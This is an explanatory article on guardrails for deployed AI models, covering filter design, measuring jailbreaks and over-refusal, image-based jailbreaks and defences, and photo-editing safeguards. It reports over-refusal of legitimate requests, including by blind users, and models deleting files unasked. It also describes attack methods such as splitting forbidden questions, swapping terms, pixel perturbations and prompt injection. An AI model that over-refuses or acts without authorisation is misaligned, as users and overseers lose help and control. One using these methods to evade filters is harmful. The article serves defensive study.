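# Guardrails on deployed AI models: what they block, what new capabilities expose, and what they cost users

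## What guardrails are and how they are measured

A guardrail is any measure that limits what a deployed AI model will produce or do. Developers add guardrails because a general-purpose model learns from a vast body of text and pictures and can produce undesirable content, meaning material that the developer's policy or the law prohibits. Examples include help with weapons and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model, including programs that check inputs and outputs, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and rules about who may use which features.

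Guardrails fail in two ways. Some users get what the developer meant to withhold by using a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. Others make a legitimate request and are refused, which researchers call over-refusal. Reducing one kind of failure often increases the other, and testers measure the two on different sets of requests, so a single good score can be weak evidence that the guardrails work well overall.

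No developer can promise to remove both failures for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, however carefully the developer words them. The proof does not establish how often guardrails fail in practice, which only testing can show.

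### Where a guardrail can act

A user might ask a chatbot how much of a common garden pesticide would make a person seriously ill. The same words could come from a parent whose child has been in the shed, a toxicology student, or someone planning a poisoning.

If nothing stops this question sooner, the next guardrail is the model's own training. Before release, developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer. Many also add adversarial training, which exposes the model to jailbreak attempts so that it learns to resist them. A trained refusal can draw on the whole conversation, so a toddler mentioned two messages earlier can change the answer, though the model cannot check that the toddler exists. Trained refusals also tend to depend more on a request's wording than on its purpose. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a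 programmer asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which a safety-trained model may refuse because the sentence resembles a violent one.

An input filter acts before the model writes anything. It is usually a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores requests or answers and flags those likely to break a rule. Blocking at this point takes little computation because the main model never runs. But the filter has access only to the request, so it can't determine whether the model would have answered the pesticide question with a dose or with the number of a poison helpline. Filters can also miss disguised requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past an input filter by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through a long and otherwise harmless text. Danger can also build up over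 many messages that are each unremarkable. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced changes to deal with this in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters cover the conversation history, encoded text and any text extracted from images, and that developers treat filters as one component among several.

An output filter reads the answer, so it can pass a reply that sends the parent to a helpline and stop one that lists dangerous doses, whatever the question looked like. But it can miss a harmful answer that makes sense only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. They addressed this with a classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the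 request.

All this checking takes time and memory, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, lists as a drawback of safety classifiers. Developers therefore check in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, describes a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. A slower model that reasons about the rules then examines only what the classifier passes on. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor numerical patterns inside Astra while it is writing. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it.

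Review after the event comes too late to stop the answer about the pesticide, but it can cover far more than one exchange. OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions and accounts, into something harmful. A filter on a single exchange would pass every step, but an investigator who looks at a month of activity might find the pattern. Human reviewers can also do things that software cannot. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company may refer a case to the police when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Between live filters and later review, OpenAI runs a system alongside Astra that can pause a task when the model appears to exceed the user's instructions, though the company accepts that harm can occur before the pause. That system cannot combine unlinked requests from a programming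 interface into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

Access rules depend on who is asking, which none of the other guardrails can establish. In its account of the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic observes that breaking into a computer system may be a crime or a paid security test, depending on who does it and with whose authorisation. Such work is dual use, meaning that it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. Under trusted access, a developer loosens the guardrails for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI reports that on one set of tasks, which involved writing code to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under its default guardrails and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for defenders. A developer can also tighten the rules for some users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*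 (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Monitoring continues even for verified users, because access rules cannot establish what they will do next or whether a thief has taken over the account.

Developers stack these layers, expecting one to catch what another misses, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls defence in depth. Stacking complicates measurement. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) points out that a classifier's good score on a set of prompts does not establish how the complete system behaves with the classifier installed. A correct flag adds no protection if the model would have refused the request anyway, while a mistaken flag can cause a refusal that the user would not otherwise have met.

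### What can go wrong

Many of the safeguards described above are meant for cases like that of the would-be poisoner, who asks for forbidden content. Such cases involve a suspicious request to catch and a suspicious user to investigate.

A model can also produce harmful content that nobody asked for. For example, a person who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts may describe this to a chatbot, which does harm if it agrees. An input filter that looks for forbidden requests would miss this because the message contains none. The correct label can also be uncertain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated answers to people in distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which were desirable. Once a model can operate software, it can take harmful actions that nobody asked for, such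 as deleting files the user wanted to keep. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate danger from malicious users and monitors for them separately.

In other cases the instruction comes from a third party. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The model may obey them as if its user had given them. Checking the user's identity or filtering only the user's message doesn't prevent this, because the user is the victim and the message is harmless.

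These differences affect what a test result covers. A developer can have excellent results on whether its model refuses weapons questions but no evidence on whether the model follows instructions from a hostile web page.

### Three measures and their limits

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that produce the forbidden output or action. A model can get a perfect score of 0% by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

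The figure also depends heavily on how the testers attack. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 14% for 15 attempts. Independence is a simplification, because real attackers adapt as they go. OpenAI published two very different results for Astra's resistance to planted instructions. In its own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan, with 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts.

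Test results also depend on which guardrails were on and where the attacks came from. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, so they measure the model's training rather than the protection the whole system provides. The fixed prompts in those tests came from programs instructed to break GPT models, so the company expects its earlier models to do worse on them. Some of the improvement from one model to the next therefore reflects the choice of test.

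The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches. A classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero but also a recall of zero.

The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a system declines, whether because of the model's training or a classifier. It reflects what users experience more closely than the false positive rate, which covers only the classifier. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures it on a set of harmless requests, using a program that detects refusals by comparing the start of each answer with stock refusal phrases. An answer that avoids those phrases counts as help, however little it contains.

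The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Researchers often use harmless requests that sound alarming, which makes the test harder but a poor estimate of how often everyday requests are refused. Results also don't generalize well from one set of requests to another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that a low rate of false blocking on one standard test did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

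*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These over-refusal rates had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the models' rates of compliance with harmful requests. Airavata, which had the highest over-refusal rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests, while some models did well on both measures. Frequent refusal therefore doesn't necessarily make a model safe. A developer adjusting a single system can still face a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but the results suggest that much depends on how well the system distinguishes the two.

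Some researchers merge the figures into one. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of refusals that were right. The drawback is that precision, and therefore the F1 score, depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set.

### A worked example: rare harm

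In an invented example, a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests, a recall of 95%. Because the other 999,900 requests are harmless, even a false positive rate of 0.5% produces about 5,000 mistaken flags. Of the roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, or about 2%. With a false positive rate of 0.05% and the same recall, the classifier would flag about 500 harmless requests, and about 16% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could mistakenly flag only 95 harmless requests, or about one in 10,500.

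The general formula, where prevalence means the share of all requests that are harmful, is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The first classifier's precision rises to 99.5% in a test where half the requests are harmful, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. For this reason *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text filter, calculates precision separately for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. When about 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the first classifier is right about 99.5% of the time, but a program that flags nothing would be right about 99.99% of the time.

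The effect also appears in real data. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on Polish-language safety classifiers, cites a comparison on real user traffic in which three classifiers had precisions of 77.7%, 31.6% and 11.4%. Perhaps a few per cent of that traffic was harmful, compared with 43.7% of one of the paper's own test sets, and the classifiers ranked differently in the two settings.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some categories of harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared finding them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For the same reason, Stefan Axelsson argued in a 2000 paper that a system for detecting intruders on a computer network needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate.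 *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits that paper.

Whether 5,000 mistaken flags are tolerable depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the answer, 5,000 legitimate requests are refused in order to stop 95 harmful ones. A developer might accept that for biological weapons but probably not for rude jokes. If the flag only sends the request to a more careful check, the mistakes mainly add computing time. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%.

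### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A classifier typically gives each request a score and flags requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Mistaken flags can be reduced from 5,000 to 500 in two very different ways. The table continues the invented example. The 70 in its second row is an illustration, since the real loss would depend on how the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap.

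| | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 70 | about 500 | about 12% |
| Better classifier | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |

Raising the threshold lets through thousands of harmless requests and every harmful request whose score lies between the old and new thresholds. Lowering it blocks more of both. A developer may do this deliberately, as Anthropic does when it sets a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to block. A better classifier separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately, so the developer can reduce both kinds of error or use the whole improvement to reduce one of them.

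OpenAI's published figures on biology questions contain both patterns. They concern refusals by the model itself, but the reasoning is the same.

| | Safe responses to severe requests | Harmless requests not over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored considerably higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking on helpfulness but slightly lower on safety. Astra then scored higher than Sol on safety but lower on helpfulness. Astra still scored higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking on both measures. Moving the boundary between requests the models answer and requests they refuse could explain each step on its own, but not the overall improvement on both measures.

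A fair comparison of two classifiers holds the rate of one type of error fixed and compares the rate of the other. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how well the classifiers resisted attack. From their oldest system to their newest, the refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and serious vulnerabilities fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attack queries. These refusal rates include correct refusals, but harmful requests are so rare that most of any change is likely to come from refusals of harmless ones.

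A safety classifier can score better on average across all thresholds but worse at the threshold a developer needs, such as one that allows few false positives. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a safety classifier reason before giving a verdict improved its overall accuracy. But when the false positive rate was held to 1%, one classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe material without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

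### Why new capabilities open new ways in

Every figure so far comes from a particular kind of traffic. Developers train a guardrail on certain inputs, outputs and actions, and test it on similar ones. A new capability adds a kind that was in neither the training data nor the tests. For example, a filter that reads only typed text misses the words in a photograph once a chatbot accepts pictures, and a filter built to read written answers can't check the pictures a chatbot produces.

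Actions are even harder to judge, because a harmful one may look ordinary. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI systems that manage computer infrastructure, gives the example of a command that prunes old data from a database. The command is routine and is dangerous only if the backup has failed. It contains no harmful language for a classifier to detect, and even a classifier that interpreted the command perfectly could not identify the danger without information about the backup.

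Adding types of input and output also multiplies the routes an attack can take. A system that takes in text and produces text has one pairing of input and output to defend. A system that accepts text and images and produces text, images and actions has six, and an attack may begin in one form and end in another. An attack success rate measured on the text-to-text route still holds for that route but provides no evidence about the other five.

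Ordinary users also start sending new kinds of material, such as photographs of rashes, receipts and their own children, none of which resembles the harmless requests the developer used to set the threshold. Nobody knows how much of this material the guardrails will block until someone measures the false positive rate on it.

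## Image input: GPT-4V in 2023 and image attacks since

In September 2023 OpenAI began letting GPT-4 users upload images. They could photograph a restaurant menu or a broken bicycle and ask about it. The company called this version GPT-4V, with V for vision. It is a multimodal model, meaning one that takes in or produces more than text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how the company prepared the model for release. OpenAI trained GPT-4V the same way as GPT-4, first to predict the next word using a large collection of text and images, and then to give answers that human trainers preferred. Training ended in 2022, and outside users got access in March 2023, six months before the general release. OpenAI used what it learned from them to adjust its tests and guardrails.

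### Early access and the rules on faces

Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for visually impaired people, built GPT-4V into its app so that blind users could photograph something and get a description. Nearly 200 people tested it between March and early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers found the model could make basic errors with great confidence. One reported that when it read a menu, it listed an item that wasn't there. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

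OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other early users access over three months and sampled their traffic from July and August. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including questions like "who is this?" The company looked in particular for requests to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

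Image input needed new rules because users could now ask who was in a photograph, whether it showed an actor in a film still or a stranger they had photographed on a train. OpenAI trained the model to refuse both requests, and to refuse to say whether two photographs show the same person. The model also refused most requests to state someone's age or race. Another rule covered what the card calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image can't support, such as what job a woman does or which of two people is more dangerous.

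To test the rule against identifying people, OpenAI used public photo collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of its own employees to represent less public people. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify the people shown, and its accuracy at naming them fell to 0%.

Much of the burden of these restrictions fell on blind users. OpenAI reported in its system card that Be My Eyes testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, but it left open whether visually impaired people should have special access and whether the model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing. The company described its ban on ungrounded inferences as conservative and hoped to relax it where the risk was low. When the AI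 could not help, users could switch to a human volunteer, but the card has no figures on how many did so because of a refusal.

### What the red team found

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to misuse it. OpenAI grouped the findings of GPT-4V's outside expert red-teamers into six areas: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and visual vulnerabilities. Many of the findings concern mistakes that would harm a user who wasn't trying to misuse the model.

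GPT-4V could follow complex scientific diagrams, but it sometimes merged two neighbouring labels into a term that doesn't exist. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. When the experts asked how to make certain dangerous chemicals, it gave some information, but errors made the information less useful. Such errors give some protection against misuse, but less as models improve. Medically trained testers found that the model could read the same kind of scan correctly at some times and wrongly at others, and that it could confuse a patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function.

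An early version of GPT-4V talked about a woman's body weight when asked to advise her based on a picture of her. The experts also showed the model the flags of several states and asked which state to move to, and it favoured whichever flag came first. They found that it could write text to accompany a misleading image. The system card cites research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement when a picture appears beside it.

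GPT-4V usually refused hateful content requests when a user named a well-known hate group, but it was less consistent when the only clue was a symbol or a portrait. For example, it could explain the historic meaning of the Templar cross without recognising that modern hate groups had adopted it.

This round did not focus on weapons because OpenAI judged that image input did not meaningfully change what the model could do in that area. The company now uses images in one of its biology tests, a set of 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the median expert scored 22.1% and that every model tested scored higher.

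### Guardrails carried over and a filter for pictured words

Some of GPT-4's protections worked unchanged on GPT-4V. OpenAI found that the new model refused forbidden text requests as reliably as the text-only one, and the company's existing classifiers still monitored typed prompts and written answers. OpenAI also reused a check from its image generator, DALL-E, to detect sexually explicit uploads.

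These guardrails could catch a request whose text or picture was objectionable by itself, but they were weaker when both looked harmless and only the combination was dangerous. To cover such cases, OpenAI took written requests that the model should refuse and replaced some of the words with matching pictures. Human reviewers removed poor examples, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse the rest. It used examples from the red team to train the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences. In internal tests after this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences.

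OpenAI ran uploaded images through optical character recognition (OCR), which converts writing in pictures into ordinary text. An existing moderation classifier then scored the extracted text as if the user had typed it, so the company didn't need a new classifier for writing in images.

### What the 2023 tests measured

OpenAI tested this protection with screenshots of text requests that the model should refuse. The wording stayed the same, so the test showed whether changing a request from text to an image was enough to get past the guardrails. The trained model and the added filter together refused 100% of the requests, which met OpenAI's internal target.

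That score comes from testing the two guardrails together on a fixed set of known requests, so it doesn't show how either would perform alone or how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, because a system that refused every screenshot would score 100% too. None of the evaluations listed in the card measures how often the model refused harmless questions about images.

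After the extra training, the share of responses with the correct refusal style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI counted a refusal's style as correct only if it was concise. The model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's tests, so the 50% score means that about half of those refusals were too long or otherwise in the wrong form. A terse refusal can be less useful than one that explains the problem.

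### How a picture reaches the model

A language model works on lists of numbers, so a picture must take that form before the model can use it. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide the process into three steps:

image numbers = image encoder(picture), and text numbers = text encoder(words)

joint representation = fusion(image numbers, text numbers)

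answer = decoder(joint representation)

The image encoder is a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers representing what the picture contains. Fusion combines these with the numbers for the user's words, usually in one of two ways, according to *COMIC* (2026). With projection, a small added network converts the encoder's output into the form that the language model uses for words. With cross-attention, the language model retrieves information from the encoder's output while it processes the text.

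Safety training on text teaches the model to refuse when certain patterns appear in these numbers. A photograph of a gun may bring up the same topic as the word "gun" without producing the same pattern. The model can then understand the picture well enough to answer a question about it but not apply the refusal it learned from text.

A common explanation for this gap is that safety training includes too few harmful images. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) argues that in many cases the model has learned to refuse a request in text, but the refusal doesn't carry over to an image with the same meaning. If so, developers might be able to correct the problem in a finished model instead of training it on more examples.

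*MMAligner* (2026) compared how often four open models refused unsafe requests with and without images. Adding images lowered the average refusal rate by 31.61%, and two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests with images. The models still mostly understood what the user wanted, since between 83.05% and 97.67% of the responses that were not refusals addressed the unsafe purpose.

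In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's internal state, the list of numbers it holds after reading the last word of a request. Harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered formed three separate groups. This suggests that the models detected the harm even in the requests they answered, and many of those answers included a safety warning. When the researchers pushed the internal states of refused requests towards those of the harmful requests that had been answered, 67.7–80.1% of the refusals turned into harmful answers, which makes it more likely that this shift in internal state causes the failure.

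Most of that evidence comes from requests with openly harmful text. The result can differ when the text is innocent and only the picture reveals the danger. In such cases, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models overlooked the dangerous detail, while others noticed it but didn't consider it when deciding whether to answer. "Recognises but fails to refuse" therefore seems to describe many failures but not all.

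Evidence also conflicts on whether adding any picture at all weakens a model. Wei and colleagues report that adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, by 28.13%. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested five other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 313 harmful requests. On most of these models, plain requests rarely succeeded, with or without an unrelated harmless picture, while images built for an attack succeeded much more often. The effect of a blank image may therefore be a weakness of particular models, while the picture's content appears to matter more generally.

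### Words, scenes and pixels

Image attacks can use words shown in the picture, the meaning of the scene, or small changes to the pixels, and each type needs a different filter.

The OCR filter from 2023 remains the obvious choice for checking words in images. Its accuracy depends on how well the software reads the writing and how well the classifier judges the extracted text. It can fail if the words are harmful only in combination with the typed question. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, those models can crop and transform images while they reason, so a filter that reads only the original upload may have checked a different picture from the one the model uses. The same kind of filter matters for AI agents that read web pages from screenshots, because the writing may come from a third party.

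OCR doesn't help when the meaning depends on what the image shows rather than on any writing in it. A photograph of a garden shed contains little writing, and "how much of this would I need?" is harmless as text, so a filter has to assess the two together. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier that can do this. It takes text, an image or both, along with a question about whether the content breaks a given rule, and answers yes or no. A developer can change the rule by changing the question, whereas many older classifiers use a fixed list of forbidden categories.

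A guardrail that reads the image and text together must still work out what the user is referring to. If the shed contains both fertiliser and rat poison, the danger depends on which one "this" means. *COMIC* criticises existing guardrails for judging the image and text as a whole, without identifying what the user wants to do and to which object. Its proposed filter pairs each requested action with its target before the model answers.

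Some researchers have hoped to screen out attack images with less computation by measuring simple properties, such as how much fine detail an image contains. Chen and colleagues tested the variety of pixel values and the size of the compressed file, but neither reliably separated pieces of attack images from ordinary photographs. On one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate fell by about 12 percentage points when the images no longer matched the request. A filter that examines only the image would miss whether it matches the request.

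Pixel attacks don't depend on anything a person would notice. The attacker uses calculations on a model to find small changes to the image that alter how the encoder represents it. One common limit on the size of the changes is:

largest change to any pixel value ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number chosen so that the altered picture looks the same to a human. Jain and colleagues explain that multimodal models inherit this weakness from their encoders, which developers often train on images alone before joining them to a language model. Changes designed to fool an ordinary image classifier can therefore fool the encoder too.

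OCR finds no writing in such a picture, and a classifier looking for a dangerous scene may find an ordinary one. An output filter has a better chance of catching the attack because it checks the answer instead of the image, so it could also catch attacks that use words or scenes. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small text classifier flagged most of the harmful answers produced by one of its visual attacks and rarely flagged refusals. A monitor could also check the model's internal state, which the altered image must change for the attack to work.

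### Image safety in current models

Developers now publish separate safety scores for image input. OpenAI introduced its current tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The tests combine text and images in requests that the model should not fulfil. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe responses to 96.9% of the requests on extremism, 97.9% on hate, 98.2% on self-harm and 99.0% on erotic content. Like the company's jailbreak tests, these covered only the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally did better on the same tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

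GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower on the text tests, with 82.7% on hate and 87.8% on self-harm. OpenAI built those tests around difficult conversations that its earlier models had not handled well, so the text and image sets differ in difficulty as well as form, and the gap doesn't show that the model is safer with images.

Azulay and colleagues compared similar attacks in visual and textual form. With five attempts each, visual attacks succeeded on 40.9% of harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and textual attacks on 10.7%. Some other models were about equally vulnerable to both forms, and some textual attacks succeeded more often than their visual counterparts, so a model's safety on text doesn't predict its safety on images.

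OpenAI's high scores come from different tests, so they don't conflict with these results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes safety evaluations as fragmented, with many limited to one type of input or one type of threat. That makes it hard to tell whether image safety across the industry is keeping up with model capabilities.

### What the defences gain and what they cost

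Researchers have proposed ways to strengthen models against image attacks without retraining them. Wei and colleagues compared five.

AdaShield adds a written safety instruction to the prompt. ECSO converts the picture into a text description so that the refusals the model learned from text can apply. CMRM and ShiftDC change the model's internal state as it runs. CMRM moves the state back towards what it would have been with text alone, and ShiftDC removes a component associated with the difference between harmless and harmful inputs.

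The researchers' own method, JRS-Rem, tries to remove only the part of the picture's influence that suppresses refusal. It first measures how far the picture moves the internal state:

shift = state with picture − state with text alone

It then calculates how much of that shift points from the average refused request towards the average harmful request that the model answered. If *d* is an arrow of length one in that direction, the amount is:

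*s* = shift · *d*

When *s* is more than 20% of the length of the whole shift, the method subtracts *s* × *d* from the state and leaves the rest unchanged. The percentage was usually above 30% for successful attacks and below 10% for harmless requests, so the researchers set the threshold between them.

The table shows their results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack success rate comes from harmful requests paired with a related picture that also contains words. The other columns are scores on ordinary image tasks, where higher is better. MM-Vet tests a mixture of visual skills, ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and MME tests perception and reasoning.

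| Defence | Attack success rate | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1,292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1,505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

AdaShield prevented most of the attacks, but the model's ScienceQA score fell by more than a third. ECSO gave similar protection with a smaller drop in the score, perhaps because a text description of the image preserves much of the information needed to answer a science question. CMRM stopped few attacks and more than halved the MM-Vet and MME scores, which suggests that it removed much of the useful information in the picture. Anyone choosing a defence therefore can't assume that more protection means a larger drop in scores.

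JRS-Rem did best overall, though its inventors ran the comparison. It was less effective when the text was harmless and the harmful meaning came from the image. On one set of such requests, it reduced the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 67.0% to 35.3%, compared with a reduction from 76.1% to 11.3% against a pixel attack. Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 19 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so a company that rents a model from another developer can't install it. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks that use only text.

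A defence can score well on science questions and still refuse legitimate requests about sensitive pictures. A photograph of a bruise or a kitchen knife is more likely to trigger a mistaken refusal than a diagram of the water cycle. MOSSBench tests for such refusals with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL refused 40.3% of these requests when given a general safety instruction. The same instruction had little effect on VisionReasoner, and it did not reliably make either model safer on the study's own tests of harmful image requests. Additional training caused fewer mistaken refusals than the instruction did on Qwen3-VL, and it also increased correct refusals. A written instruction is quick and inexpensive to add, but it can make some models refuse many legitimate requests.

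A model with a low over-refusal rate can still behave erratically. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) checks whether a model's decision to answer stays the same after realistic changes to the image. For example, a model that answers a question about a photograph should not refuse when the user retakes the photograph in poorer light. The test also gives credit for safe completion, in which the model helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest.

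A separate filter leaves the model unchanged but adds a delay and can flag harmless content. The classifier in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) took 76 milliseconds to check an image with text, compared with 118 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Users would hardly notice either delay. The Nemotron classifier was strongest where a decision depended on the image, while the text classifier Qwen3Guard did better on established text-only tests. The Nemotron classifier wrongly flagged few school diagrams or university-level questions with pictures. Most of its mistaken flags were on scanned documents, which can resemble private information, so people who photograph a form or official letter to get help understanding it are among the most likely to be affected.

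## Editing photographs of real people: ChatGPT and Grok

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that could return an altered version of a user's photograph instead of only replying in text. Users could ask it to tidy the background of a portrait, but they could also ask for a sexual picture of someone they knew. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a similar feature on Musk's social network X. OpenAI had released its generator with several layers of checks, whereas X and xAI announced their main restrictions only after sexualised images of real people had spread across the network.

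### GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three abilities that set the new image generator apart from earlier ones: it could transform one or more uploaded pictures, produce images that looked like photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including instructions to put readable text in an image. OpenAI warned that without guardrails the generator could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them, or draw diagrams for making weapons.

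ChatGPT's main chat model received each request first and could decline to start the image generator. If it went ahead, classifiers checked the text and any uploaded images and could still stop the process. After the generator made an image, more classifiers checked it, along with a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules.

OpenAI tested the filters alone and then together with the chat model's refusals. The table turns its scores into failure rates.

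| Test set | Guardrails | Unsafe results | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside red-teamers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Conversations written by programs | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Text prompts based on real use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

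In the red-teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal. Many of the legitimate requests in that set were probably borderline, because the red-teamers were looking for the limits of the rules. Over-refusal was below 1% on the prompts based on real use, but those prompts contained only text, so the result does not show how often ChatGPT wrongly refused to edit someone's photograph.

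### Rules on children and public figures

At launch, OpenAI banned all edits to realistic pictures of children. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier that labeled each upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. A picture with both was labeled as showing a child, so a parent could not use ChatGPT to brighten a family photograph. OpenAI said it would consider allowing such edits later.

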